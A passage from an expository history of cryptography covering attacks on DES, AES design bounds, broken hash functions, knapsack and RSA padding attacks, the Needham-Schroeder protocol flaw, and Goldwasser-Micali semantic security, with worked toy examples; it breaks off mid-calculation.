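IBM seems not to have foreseen linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. The attack uses equations relating a few bits of the plaintext, ciphertext and key that hold slightly more or less than half the time. In the fifth S-box of DES, for example, one input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, when chance would give 32. The analyst chains such approximations through the rounds, then tests whether the resulting equation holds more or less than half the time over many messages, which reveals information about the key. If the equation's probability differs from one half by ε, the analyst needs roughly 1/ε² messages to detect the difference.

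The attack needs about 2^43 known plaintexts. Matsui (1994), in *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reports running it on twelve computers. They recovered a full DES key in fifty days, forty of which were spent generating the messages. Junod (2001), in *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack*, repeated the experiment 21 times and found that the attack worked better than Matsui had expected. In 85 per cent of cases, the search took no more than 2^41 DES operations.

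Coppersmith recalls that IBM had a rule against S-boxes that were too nearly linear, but it covered only one output bit at a time, and the weakness in the fifth S-box involves all four together. He recommended extending the rule to every combination of output bits in future ciphers. *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, by Biham and Biryukov, describes a third method faster than brute force, with a complexity of about 2^50, and gives criteria for S-boxes that would be immune to it.

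None of the three methods threatened users of DES much. Coppersmith pointed out that an attacker can try keys on his own computer, but for a differential attack he must get the victim's machine to encipher 2^47 messages, which come to more than a thousand terabytes. Linear cryptanalysis needs less text, but Coppersmith still judged it harder than trying all the keys.

The short key eventually made DES unsafe, as critics had warned in the 1970s, though they had been wrong about the S-boxes. In 1997 a large network of computers found a key in about five months. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a search machine for less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. It had searched only a quarter of the keys by then, and on average it would have needed nearly five days. EFF (1999)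 reported that in January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in under 23 hours.

### How AES answers the attacks

Users could extend the life of DES by applying it three times with different keys, but this was slow. In 1997 NIST began to look for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and it chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. By then designers already knew about differential and linear cryptanalysis when they started work on a cipher. In *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, Daemen and Rijmen (2001) present a cipher structure for which they can prove limits on both attacks.

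AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in four columns. In each round, every byte passes through an S-box. The cipher then shifts the rows, which moves the four bytes of each column to four different columns. Finally, it mixes the bytes within each column and adds a round key. If the two messages differ anywhere in a column, the differing bytes before and after mixing total at least five, so a single differing byte always becomes four.

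Any trail over four rounds therefore has at least 25 active S-boxes. At least one column carries a difference through the second round's mixing step, and at least five of its bytes differ, counting those before and after mixing. Because of the row shifts, the bytes before mixing come from different columns of the first round's mixing step, and the bytes after it go to different columns of the third round's. So at least five columns in those two steps carry a difference, and each has at least five differing bytes of its own. Each of these bytes enters or leaves a different S-box, which gives at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

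For any input difference, at most four of the 256 inputs to the AES S-box produce a given output difference. This is a probability of 4/256, or 2^-6. A four-round trail therefore has a probability of at most

(2^-6)^25 = 2^-150.

A 128-bit block allows only 2^127 pairs of messages with a given difference, so even an attacker who could encipher all of them should not expect one to follow a given four-round differential trail in AES. The minimum of 25 active S-boxes over four rounds also limits linear cryptanalysis, since a single chain of approximations would need about 2^150 known messages. AES has ten or more rounds, depending on key length.

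The bound of 2^-150 applies to a single trail, which specifies the difference after every round. An attacker normally cares only about the differences at the start and the end, and many trails may connect the two. Daemen and Rijmen call this start-and-end pair a differential and give its probability as the sum of the probabilities of all its trails, which the bound does not limit. Daemen and Rijmen (2007) note that the bounds in the original design documents concern trails. Cryptographers investigated whole differentials separately, and by 2007 they had a bound of about 2^-113 for four rounds. This bound is much weaker, but a differential with that probability would still be far too unlikely to use in a practical attack.

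The bound is also an average over independent round keys, whereas AES calculates all its round keys from one short key. For any particular set of round keys, a whole number of the 2^127 pairs with a trail's input difference follow that trail. If the trail's average probability is 2^-150, at most one set in about eight million has any pair that follows it. For those sets, the trail has a probability of at least 2^-127.

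Other attacks do not use trails. If an attacker enciphers 256 messages that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, then after three rounds of AES the XOR of the 256 results is zero in every byte, whatever the key. Daemen and Rijmen knew of this pattern from one of their earlier ciphers and allowed for it when they set the number of rounds. Gilbert and Minier (2000) acknowledged that Rijndael's mixing step prevents good trails, then found another way to distinguish four of its inner rounds from a random permutation. The bound also assumes that both messages use the same key. In 2009 cryptographers found an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations, for an attacker who can obtain messages enciphered under several keys related in ways he has chosen. Users can avoid this by choosing keys at random. The bound does not protect against an attacker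 who recovers the key by timing the computer or measuring its power consumption.

The proof therefore rules out one kind of attack on AES. Confidence in the rest of the design comes from years of failed attempts to break it. In the ordinary setting with one secret key, analysts have found no practical attack on the full cipher. The practical attacks that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 work only against reduced versions.

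### The AES contest and a secret cipher

NIST ran the search for AES as an open contest. It received 21 designs, accepted 15 that met its formal requirements, and invited comments from anyone. Every team had a motive to attack the others' ciphers. In August 1999, NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. It thought all five were secure enough, so speed and ease of implementation strongly influenced its choice of Rijndael in October 2000. *AES and the Wide Trail Design Strategy* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2002) describes the standard as having 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

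The mathematician Susan Landau writes that rival cryptographers discovered the flaw in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the first public meeting on the candidates in August 1998. With a 128-bit key, Magenta's six rounds used the two halves of the key in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. Because this order is the same forwards and backwards, enciphering and deciphering were almost the same operation. The rivals used the symmetry to find the key with about 2^64 chosen plaintexts and a similar amount of work, instead of 2^128. The attack was far from practical, but it ended Magenta's chances before anyone had relied on the cipher.

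The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected films on DVD, was introduced in 1996, but its owners disclosed it only to manufacturers who signed a licence. In 1999 programmers extracted the method from a software player and published it. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson showed how weak it was.

CSS has a short, 40-bit key. It loads 16 bits of the key into one shift register (a simple circuit that generates a stream of bits) and 24 into another, adds the two streams, and uses the result to scramble the film. An analyst who knows a few bytes of the combined stream can try all 65,536 settings of the smaller register. For each setting, he subtracts its stream from the known bytes, works out what the larger register must contain, and checks whether the result fits. The 40-bit key therefore gives only about 16 bits of security. Any competent reviewer could have found this weakness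 before 1996. By 1999 consumers had bought millions of players and discs that depended on the cipher, so the industry could not replace it.

NIST's history concludes that security by obscurity does not work, citing many secret ciphers that analysts broke after those ciphers were in wide use, including ones in digital mobile phones and video disc players. But NIST had its own open process to defend, and its examples are not a fair sample, because outsiders hear about a secret cipher mainly when someone exposes it. DES had also benefited from secret expertise, since IBM and the NSA knew of an attack that academics took another fifteen years to find. A cipher needs capable analysts to attack it before anyone depends on it. A government agency may employ enough of them, but a consortium of film studios and electronics companies evidently did not, and publishing the cipher is the cheapest way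 to find more.

### Replacing broken hash functions

The AES contest chose a replacement for a cipher whose key had become too short. Standards bodies faced a harder problem when analysts exploited structural flaws to break hash functions already used across the internet.

MD5, which the American cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, produces a 128-bit digest, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 operations. In 1996 the German cryptanalyst Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its main component and advised designers to stop using MD5, but most continued. In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and three colleagues presented collisions for the whole function, which they had found with a form of differential cryptanalysis in about an hour on a large IBM computer. Hash functions are more exposed to this technique than ciphers because they have no secret key, so the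 analyst can see every intermediate value and adjust the messages to make the difficult early steps of the trail succeed with certainty.

In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack on SHA-1, the American standard, which has a 160-bit digest. They estimated that a collision would take 2^69 operations instead of 2^80, about 2,000 times less work but still too much for them to produce one. In 2007, before anyone had produced a collision, NIST announced a contest modeled on the one for AES. It had received 64 designs by the deadline in October 2008, and analysts broke several within months. NIST reduced the field to 14 and then to five, chose Keccak in 2012, and published it as SHA-3 in 2015.

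Liu and colleagues, including Wang, trace SHA-3 to the MD5 collisions, but the attack on SHA-1 probably mattered at least as much to NIST, because SHA-1 was its own standard. NIST also worried about SHA-2, a 2001 family of functions with a structure similar to SHA-1's, and wanted a successor built on different principles. Keccak keeps a large internal state, absorbs the message into it block by block, and then squeezes out the digest. Nobody extended Wang's attacks to the full SHA-2, so most users who gave up SHA-1 moved to SHA-2, and SHA-3 became the backup.

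Users were slower to respond than the standards bodies. In 2008 some certificate authorities still signed with MD5, which allowed researchers to use a collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012, eight years after Wang's announcement and sixteen after Dobbertin's warning, analysts of Flame, spyware found mainly in the Middle East, discovered that its makers had used another MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

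The withdrawal of SHA-1 went better. In February 2017, twelve years after the theoretical break, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, which took roughly 2^63 computations of the function to produce. By then SHA-2 and SHA-3 were both standards, and the makers of the main web browsers were already ending support for SHA-1 certificates.

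## Broken public-key schemes and protocols, 1976 to 1998

DES and AES work only if the sender and receiver already share a secret key. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman proposed a way for strangers to start a private conversation over an open line. Their paper explained what a public-key cipher should do but did not contain a working one. Ralph Merkle and Hellman soon devised one, the knapsack system, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised another, RSA.

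A public-key cipher gives an analyst more to work with than DES does. The public key is a disguised form of the private key, and the analyst can study it indefinitely without intercepting any messages. He can also encipher as many plaintexts as he wants. And because the system is meant to let strangers communicate, he may be one of the people using it.

### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

The knapsack problem is to find which whole numbers in a list, called weights, add up to a given total. With five weights, one can try all 32 combinations. With 100 weights, the best known general method takes at least 2^50 steps. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case of it would also solve a large class of other problems quickly. Mathematicians have worked on many of those problems for decades without finding a fast method.

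To turn the problem into a cipher, the receiver publishes a list of weights. The sender writes the message in bits, adds up the weights that correspond to the 1s, and sends the total. An eavesdropper must solve a knapsack problem to recover the message, and so must the receiver unless she has a shortcut.

Merkle and Hellman's shortcut starts from a private superincreasing sequence, in which each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. Such a sequence makes the problem easy. To disguise the sequence, the receiver chooses a modulus larger than the sum of the weights, here 61, and a multiplier, here 17. She multiplies each weight by 17, divides by 61 and publishes the remainder.

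| Private weight | Multiplied by 17 | Public weight (remainder after division by 61) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 7 | 119 | 58 |
| 14 | 238 | 55 |
| 30 | 510 | 22 |

To send 01101, the sender adds 51, 58 and 22 and transmits 131. The receiver reverses the disguise by multiplying by 18, because 17 × 18 = 306 is one more than a multiple of 61. She gets 131 × 18 = 2358, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 61. The weight 30 must be part of 40, since the other four add up to only 26. That leaves 10, so 14 is too large, 7 fits, and the remaining 3 is also a weight. These are the second, third and fifth weights, so the message is 01101.

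A real system would have had about 100 weights, with private weights between 100 and 200 bits long. According to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus. But its public key would have been about 20,000 bits long, and its ciphertexts twice as long as the messages.

Specialists distrusted the system from the start, partly because it leaked a little information about every message. In the example, only 51 and 55 are odd, so an eavesdropper who sees the odd total 131 knows that the sender included exactly one of them. Nobody ever managed to exploit this leak. Shamir and Zippel (1978), in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, broke a simplified version but found that the full system seemed to resist their attack. In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks*, Shamir argued that,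 under certain assumptions, finding the hidden sequence was as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. In the spring of 1982, he announced that he could quickly find an equivalent sequence.

Shamir's attack uses the fact that the multiplication does not fully hide the smallest private weights. If an analyst knew the numbers 18 and 61, he would notice that

34 × 18 = 10 × 61 + 2
51 × 18 = 15 × 61 + 3
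58 × 18 = 17 × 61 + 7

The remainders are small, so the fractions 10/34, 15/51 and 17/58 are all slightly below 18/61. The analyst knows only the denominators, which are public weights, but he can look for numerators that bring the fractions unusually close together. In a system with 100 weights, the fractions for the five smallest private weights lie within about 2^-300 of one another. This is so unlikely by chance that usually only one set of numerators fits. The analyst does not know which public weights correspond to the five smallest private ones, so he tries every choice of five. Shamir realised that a recent algorithm by the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra could find the numerators in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of weights.

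The fractions give the analyst an approximate value for the secret ratio 18/61, which is enough. In the example, any ratio between 5/17 and 13/44 works, including 23/78. If he multiplies each public weight by 23 and divides by 78, the remainders are 2, 3, 8, 17 and 38, another superincreasing sequence. He then multiplies the ciphertext 131 by 23, divides by 78, and splits the remainder, 49, into 38, 8 and 3. This again gives the message 01101, though he has never learned the receiver's modulus or multiplier. Odlyzko writes that once the analyst has such an equivalent key, he can read messages about as fast as the system's designer can.

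Longer keys did not protect against Shamir's attack. In *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Lagarias showed that, for a fixed ratio of message length to ciphertext length, the share of keys that might survive falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of weights in the key.

Designers had already proposed stronger versions. The most natural one disguised the sequence several times, with a new modulus and multiplier each time, but Ernest Brickell broke this iterated system in 1984. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Odlyzko (1984) attacked simple variants of a related Merkle-Hellman system that used multiplication instead of addition. He also attacked a fast signature scheme that Shamir had designed.

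Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found attacks that assume nothing about how the designer constructed the weights. The Lagarias-Odlyzko attack turns the public weights and the ciphertext into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which the message corresponds to a point very close to the origin. If the weights are random and the ratio of their length in bits to their number is above about 1.55, the message is usually the closest point. Merkle and Hellman's ratio was about 2. The threshold later fell to about 1.06, according to a mailing-list post by bal (1993), one of the researchers who improved the attack. Finding the closest point is hard in general, but an algorithm by László Lovász worked much better in practice than anyone could prove.

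Benny Chor and Rivest responded with *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem*, which described a scheme with weights short enough to escape these attacks. The scheme was still unbroken when Odlyzko wrote his survey, but Serge Vaudenay broke it for the proposed key sizes in 1998.

The hardness of the general knapsack problem had protected none of these systems, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and most cases may still be easy. Merkle-Hellman keys were also special cases, since each had to contain a hidden easy sequence for the receiver to use. Gilles Brassard had given an early theoretical warning in 1979, when he proved that if breaking a cipher of this general kind were as hard as the NP-complete problems, a very surprising result in complexity theory would follow. Breaking Merkle-Hellman was therefore probably easier than solving knapsacks in general.

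Designers learned to test the keys that their own procedure produces rather than rely on the underlying mathematical problem's reputation for difficulty. An attack can be fatal even if it fails on some keys, and Stony Brook University's *Breaking Knapsack Cryptosystems* points out that an analyst does not need to solve every case to call a system's security into question. Later designers still published keys with exploitable structure, as the 2022 breaks of Rainbow and SIKE showed.

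### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

A protocol can fail even if nobody can break its cipher. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed a way for two network users to confirm each other's identity with public keys. In the version below, two users, Alice and Bob, get each other's public keys from a trusted server. N_A and N_B are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each generate for this one conversation.

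| Step | Sender and receiver | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to server | Alice's name, Bob's name |
| 2 | Server to Alice | Bob's public key and name, signed by the server |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | N_A and Alice's name, enciphered for Bob |
| 4 | Bob to server | Bob's name, Alice's name |
| 5 | Server to Bob | Alice's public key and name, signed by the server |
| 6 | Bob to Alice | N_A and N_B, enciphered for Alice |
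| 7 | Alice to Bob | N_B, enciphered for Bob |

*Needham-Schroeder Public Key* (Treinen, 2002) gives the same seven messages in formal notation. Alice and Bob authenticate each other through steps 3, 6 and 7. Only Bob can decipher step 3, so when N_A comes back in step 6, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice when N_B comes back in step 7, because only she can decipher step 6.

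Bob's conclusion is wrong. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an intruder, here called Mallory, who is an ordinary network user with his own public key. The attack starts when Alice opens a conversation with Mallory, which she may have good reason to do.

1. Alice sends Mallory N_A and her name, enciphered for Mallory.
2. Mallory deciphers this, enciphers the same contents for Bob, and sends them to him as if they came from Alice.
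3. Bob replies with N_A and N_B, enciphered for Alice. Mallory intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. Mallory forwards the reply to Alice unchanged. She is expecting a message from Mallory that contains N_A and a new number, and this one looks right.
5. Alice deciphers it and returns N_B to Mallory, enciphered for Mallory.
6. Mallory now knows N_B. He enciphers it for Bob and sends it.

Bob has completed the protocol and believes that Alice has opened a conversation with him. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* lists two properties that the protocol should have: the last message Bob receives comes from Alice, and only Alice and Bob know N_B. The attack violates both properties. Earlier writers had suggested that the two users could prove their identity by including the nonces in later messages, so if Bob is a bank, Mallory can use the nonces to order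 a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his name with the two nonces in step 6. When Mallory forwards this message, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's, and she stops. Lowe points out that the repair follows a rule Martín Abadi and Needham had published in 1994: if the meaning of a message depends on who a participant is, the message should name that participant explicitly. Needham and Schroeder had explained the danger in their 1978 paper, when they described a protocol for conventional ciphers. In that protocol, the server's reply to Alice names her intended correspondent, and they warned that without the name, an intruder could make Alice talk to the wrong person. But they did not apply the same reasoning to step 6 of the public-key version.

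In 1978, Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path, and could alter, copy, replay or invent messages. Lowe's intruder had no more control over the network, but Lowe made a different assumption about the users. Needham and Schroeder wanted to serve users who "choose to communicate securely", and did not consider what a dishonest user could do with an honest user's replies. In a 1999 *Keynote Address*, Needham recalled that he and Schroeder had assumed participants would behave as they were supposed to. Under that assumption, Alice never opens a conversation with Mallory, so the attack cannot start.

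Lowe showed that the protocol Needham and Schroeder had proposed was unsafe on a network where some users were dishonest. On a strict reading of the attack model, this did not break the protocol. In 1978 a designer might reasonably have pictured a network linking colleagues in research laboratories. By 1995 the internet was open to the public, and a bank could not assume that all its customers' correspondents were honest.

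This change in assumptions helps to explain why the flaw lasted 17 years in a well-known protocol that people had examined. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco observed that the protocol did not guarantee that the public keys from the server were current, so an intruder could replay an old key he had compromised. In 1989 Needham, Abadi and Michael Burrows published a formal logic for analysing such protocols, but it assumed that the participants were honest and did not reveal Lowe's attack either. The attack also mixes messages from two conversations, so someone who checks only one of them finds nothing wrong, and it leaves no trace in ordinary use. Needham and Schroeder had ended their paper by warning that protocols like theirs were prone to very subtle errors of this kind and asking other researchers to develop ways to verify such protocols.

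Lowe used one such method in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. FDR is a program that checks whether a system described in CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes, meets its specification. The user describes how each honest participant behaves, gives the intruder every action the attack model allows, and states what must never happen, such as Bob completing a conversation with Alice that she did not start. The program explores the possible orders of events. If it reaches a forbidden outcome, it prints the sequence of messages that led there, which anyone can check by hand.

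Exhaustive search suits this problem because the protocol is short but conversations can interleave in many ways, and people tend to consider only the sensible ones. FDR could find the attack only because Lowe's model included an intruder whom Alice might willingly contact. If he had copied the 1978 assumptions, an equally thorough search would have missed it.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with few participants. A program cannot search systems of every size, so Lowe proved separately that if the small system was secure, larger ones were too. His description assumed perfect encryption, so that nobody could read or alter a ciphertext without the key. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the repaired protocol is secure with real ciphers if the ciphers meet a strong definition of security against active attack.

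After Lowe's work, a protocol designer had to say which participants might be dishonest, as well as what an outsider could do to the network. The usual assumption became that the attacker is also a legitimate user.

### RSA and the server's error messages

Lowe's repair would be useless if Mallory could change the name inside Bob's enciphered reply. Some ciphers, which cryptographers call malleable, allow an attacker to change an enciphered message in a controlled way without reading it. RSA is malleable if users apply it directly to a message.

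The owner of an RSA key publishes a modulus n, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The sender enciphers a number m as c = m^e, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The owner deciphers by raising c to a secret power d. For any number s,

s^e × m^e = (s × m)^e (mod n).

Anyone who has the ciphertext of m can therefore make the ciphertext of s × m. If the owner agrees to decipher this harmless-looking ciphertext, the attacker can divide the result by s to recover m, as with ElGamal.

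Cryptographers had known this since the early 1980s, but many considered the weakness theoretical because no sensible owner would decipher strangers' messages and return the results. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* records that people generally regarded such active attackers as theoretical. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that an attacker could succeed with far less information than the deciphered message.

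In practice, users padded a message according to a standard called PKCS #1 before encrypting it with RSA. A padded block consisted of two fixed bytes, 00 and 02, then at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte, and the message. When a web browser opened a secure connection under the SSL protocol, it chose a random secret, padded it, encrypted it with the server's public key, and sent it. The server decrypted the block and checked the padding. If the format was wrong, many servers returned an error message and closed the connection.

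The error message revealed whether the deciphered number had the right format. An attacker who had recorded someone else's connection could multiply the enciphered secret by s^e, send the result to the server, and find out whether s × m began with the bytes 00 and 02. All numbers that begin with these bytes lie in one small range, so each acceptance narrowed the possible values of m.

For example, suppose the modulus is 1003, which is 17 × 59, and the server accepts only numbers from 20 to 29. The attacker has recorded the ciphertext of m = 27 from a genuine connection, so he knows that m lies between 20 and 29, but not its value. He submits the ciphertexts of 2m, 3m and so on. The server rejects all of them up to 37m and accepts 38m, because 38 × 27 = 1026, which leaves a remainder of 23. The attacker now knows that 38m leaves a remainder between 20 and 29, so given the range of m, 38m must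 lie between 1023 and 1032. The only multiple of 38 in that range is 1026, so m is 27.

With a real key, the accepted range is so large that one acceptance leaves a vast number of candidates for m. The attacker uses each answer to choose the next multiplier, and once he has narrowed m down to a single interval, each further acceptance roughly halves that interval. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about a million (2^20) chosen ciphertexts for a 1024-bit key. In his experiments with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and two million ciphertexts. He ran it against his own imitation of a server, not a commercial product.

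The attacker recovers the secret from the recorded connection and can then read everything the two sides sent, though he does not learn the server's private key. He can also use the same method to forge the server's signature under that key. The attack works because the server's responses reveal information about numbers that only the server can decrypt. It does not make RSA any easier to break as a mathematical problem.

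The SSL documents did not say clearly which errors a server should report, so how much a server revealed depended on the programmers who wrote its software. The programmer Hal Finney tested three servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the padding format. Another also checked the length and version number of the message, but it used different error messages for different faults, so the attack still worked. The third revealed nothing that an attacker could use.

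The company RSA said in *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), a notice that a reader reposted to a mailing list, that the danger was to servers that establish keys interactively, as SSL servers do, and that secure e-mail was either immune or already protected. This is plausible, since a web server will answer a million automated requests, while a person will probably not answer a million unreadable e-mails.

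Software makers issued patches, and a new version of PKCS #1 adopted a padding method by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway. The method is meant to prevent anyone from producing a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside, so an attacker who alters a recorded ciphertext should learn nothing when the server rejects it. Theorists had already formally defined security against chosen-ciphertext attack, and Bleichenbacher's result gave engineers a practical reason to use those definitions.

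The attack also changed what designers assume an attacker can observe. A server that sends identical error messages can still reveal through its response time whether a message was correctly padded. Bleichenbacher describes a program that rejects badly padded messages at once but checks a digital signature on the others before rejecting them. An attacker can tell the two cases apart by timing the response. An attack model therefore has to state everything the attacker may observe, including rejections and delays. The old format remained in use after the standard changed, and more than a decade later researchers used variants of the attack against XML Encryption, a standard for protecting data that web services exchange.

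## Provable security and the failures of proved schemes, 1982 to 2025

The formal definitions that engineers adopted after Bleichenbacher's attack grew out of work that began in 1982. Theorists began to define exactly what a cipher should achieve and to prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that had resisted every known method. Shannon had suggested such a link in 1949 but had not proved one. If the proofs worked as theorists hoped, analysts would have nothing left to attack except the underlying problem.

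### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted to let two people play cards over the telephone. Each card is sent as a ciphertext, and the game is ruined if a player can work out even the colour of a hidden card. Richard Lipton pointed out that an earlier protocol by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had this kind of fault, because a player could easily compute one bit of information about the hidden cards.

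RSA uses a trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but only the key's owner can reverse. Goldwasser and Micali, then students at Berkeley, had two objections to relying on that property alone. A function that is hard to reverse for random numbers might be easy to reverse for English sentences. It might also reveal every other bit of a message while hiding the message as a whole. They compared such a cipher to a handkerchief over the face, which doesn't stop an observer from recognising his own mother or seeing a stranger's height and hair colour.

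Their first objection applied even to a cipher with a security proof. Michael Rabin had proposed a version of RSA in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. He proved that reading such messages was as hard as factoring n. Suppose n is 77 and an analyst has a box that finds square roots modulo n. The analyst squares a random number, say 10, gets the remainder 23, and enters it in the box. If the box returns 45, another square root of 23, he subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. But this works only if the box can handle the square of a random number. A box that deciphers only English sentences would almost never return a root. If the analyst squared an English sentence instead, the box would return that same sentence, which would not help him factor n. So an analyst might be able to read every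 real message without being able to factor n.

Goldwasser and Micali therefore began by defining a cipher as semantically secure if an attacker without the ciphertext can efficiently compute everything about the plaintext that he could efficiently compute with it. If nine replies in ten are "yes", an attacker can guess "yes" and be right 90 per cent of the time, and seeing the ciphertext must not help him do noticeably better. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy, restricted to attackers with limited computing power. The restriction lets the correspondents use short keys.

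A public-key cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext cannot meet the definition. An attacker who suspects that a message is either "attack" or "retreat" can encipher both with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. A secure cipher must therefore give each message many possible ciphertexts.

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) built a scheme that encrypts a message bit by bit. The receiver publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. For each bit, the sender picks a new random x and transmits x² mod n to send a 0, or y × x² mod n to send a 1.

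If n = 77, y = 6 and the sender picks x = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. The receiver knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and that a square not divisible by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. 23 leaves 2, so the bit was 0, while 61 leaves 5, so the bit was 1. When n is large, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors of n. Gauss discussed this problem, called quadratic residuosity, in 1801.

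The cipher is inefficient because, with a 1,000-bit modulus, it turns each bit of the message into 1,000 bits of ciphertext. The work was important for its definition of security and its proof that the cipher met that definition.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is hard to check directly because it covers everything an attacker might want to know about a message. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a simpler test and proved that any cipher that passes it is semantically secure. In modern terms, the test is a game between an attacker and a referee.

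1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two messages, enciphers it, and gives the attacker the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time. The attacker's advantage measures how much better he does:

advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|.

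An attacker who is right 75 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.25, and one who is always right has an advantage of 0.5. (Some authors double the figure so that it runs from 0 to 1.) The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows. The attacker chooses both messages, so a secure cipher protects even a message he has narrowed down to two possibilities.

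In this version the attacker only listens. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon defined a stronger game, which Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, calls the generally accepted standard for a general-purpose public-key cipher. In it, the attacker may also have the referee decipher any ciphertext except the target, both before and after he receives the target. In a weaker game from 1990, he may do this only before he sees the target. Cryptographers call that a lunchtime attack, as if he had borrowed the deciphering machine while its owner was at lunch.

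Many ciphers fail the stronger game. An attacker can beat ElGamal every time by doubling the target ciphertext, because the result is no longer the target and so the referee will decrypt it. Rabin's cipher fails even more badly, because the referee now serves as the square-root box in Rabin's proof, and the attacker can follow that proof to factor n.

The game puts an attack model in a form that mathematicians can reason about. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this format to AI systems.

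### A reduction and its cost

A designer proves a cipher secure by reduction, showing how any successful attack could be used to solve the hard problem the cipher is based on. Goldwasser and Micali's reduction is short enough to follow through an example with three-bit messages.

Suppose a program can distinguish encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. It outputs 1 for 70 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. The solver changes 000 into 111 one bit at a time and measures how often the program outputs 1 on many encryptions of each message in the sequence.

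| Message | Share of encryptions for which the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| 000 | 70% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 110 | 20% |
| 111 | 10% |

The total drop is 60 points over three steps, so at least one step must account for 20 points or more. Here the step from message 100 to message 110 accounts for 45, and those messages differ only in the second bit.

The solver now receives a number z and has to decide whether it is a disguised square, which encodes 0, or not, which encodes 1. He puts z between an encryption of 1 and an encryption of 0 and gives the three numbers to the program. If z is a square, they encrypt 100, and the program outputs 1 with probability 65 per cent. Otherwise they encrypt 110, and the probability is 20 per cent. If the solver answers "square" when the program outputs 1 and "not a square" otherwise, he is right 72.5 per cent of the time on average. He can improve on this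 by multiplying z by random squares and trying again. Anyone who can distinguish the ciphertexts can therefore solve a problem that number theorists do not know how to solve.

The conclusion depends on an assumption that quadratic residuosity is hard. Goldwasser and Micali had to assume this because, as they pointed out, complexity theorists had not proved even modest lower bounds on the difficulty of the problems in their field. Their evidence was that mathematicians had tried for so long to solve quadratic residuosity and failed.

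The reduction also becomes weaker as messages get longer. With 1,000 bits, the 60 points may be spread over 1,000 steps, so that the largest drop at any step is only 0.06 points. The solver would have to run the program millions of times to detect a difference that small. This did not matter in the original theory, because a few million runs is a fixed amount of work that a long enough key will outweigh, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to choose a key length.

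Suppose that a designer proves that any attack on a scheme taking T operations yields a solution to the hard problem in 2^30 × T operations. If the best method for the hard problem takes 2^128 operations, the attack must take at least

2^128 / 2^30 = 2^98

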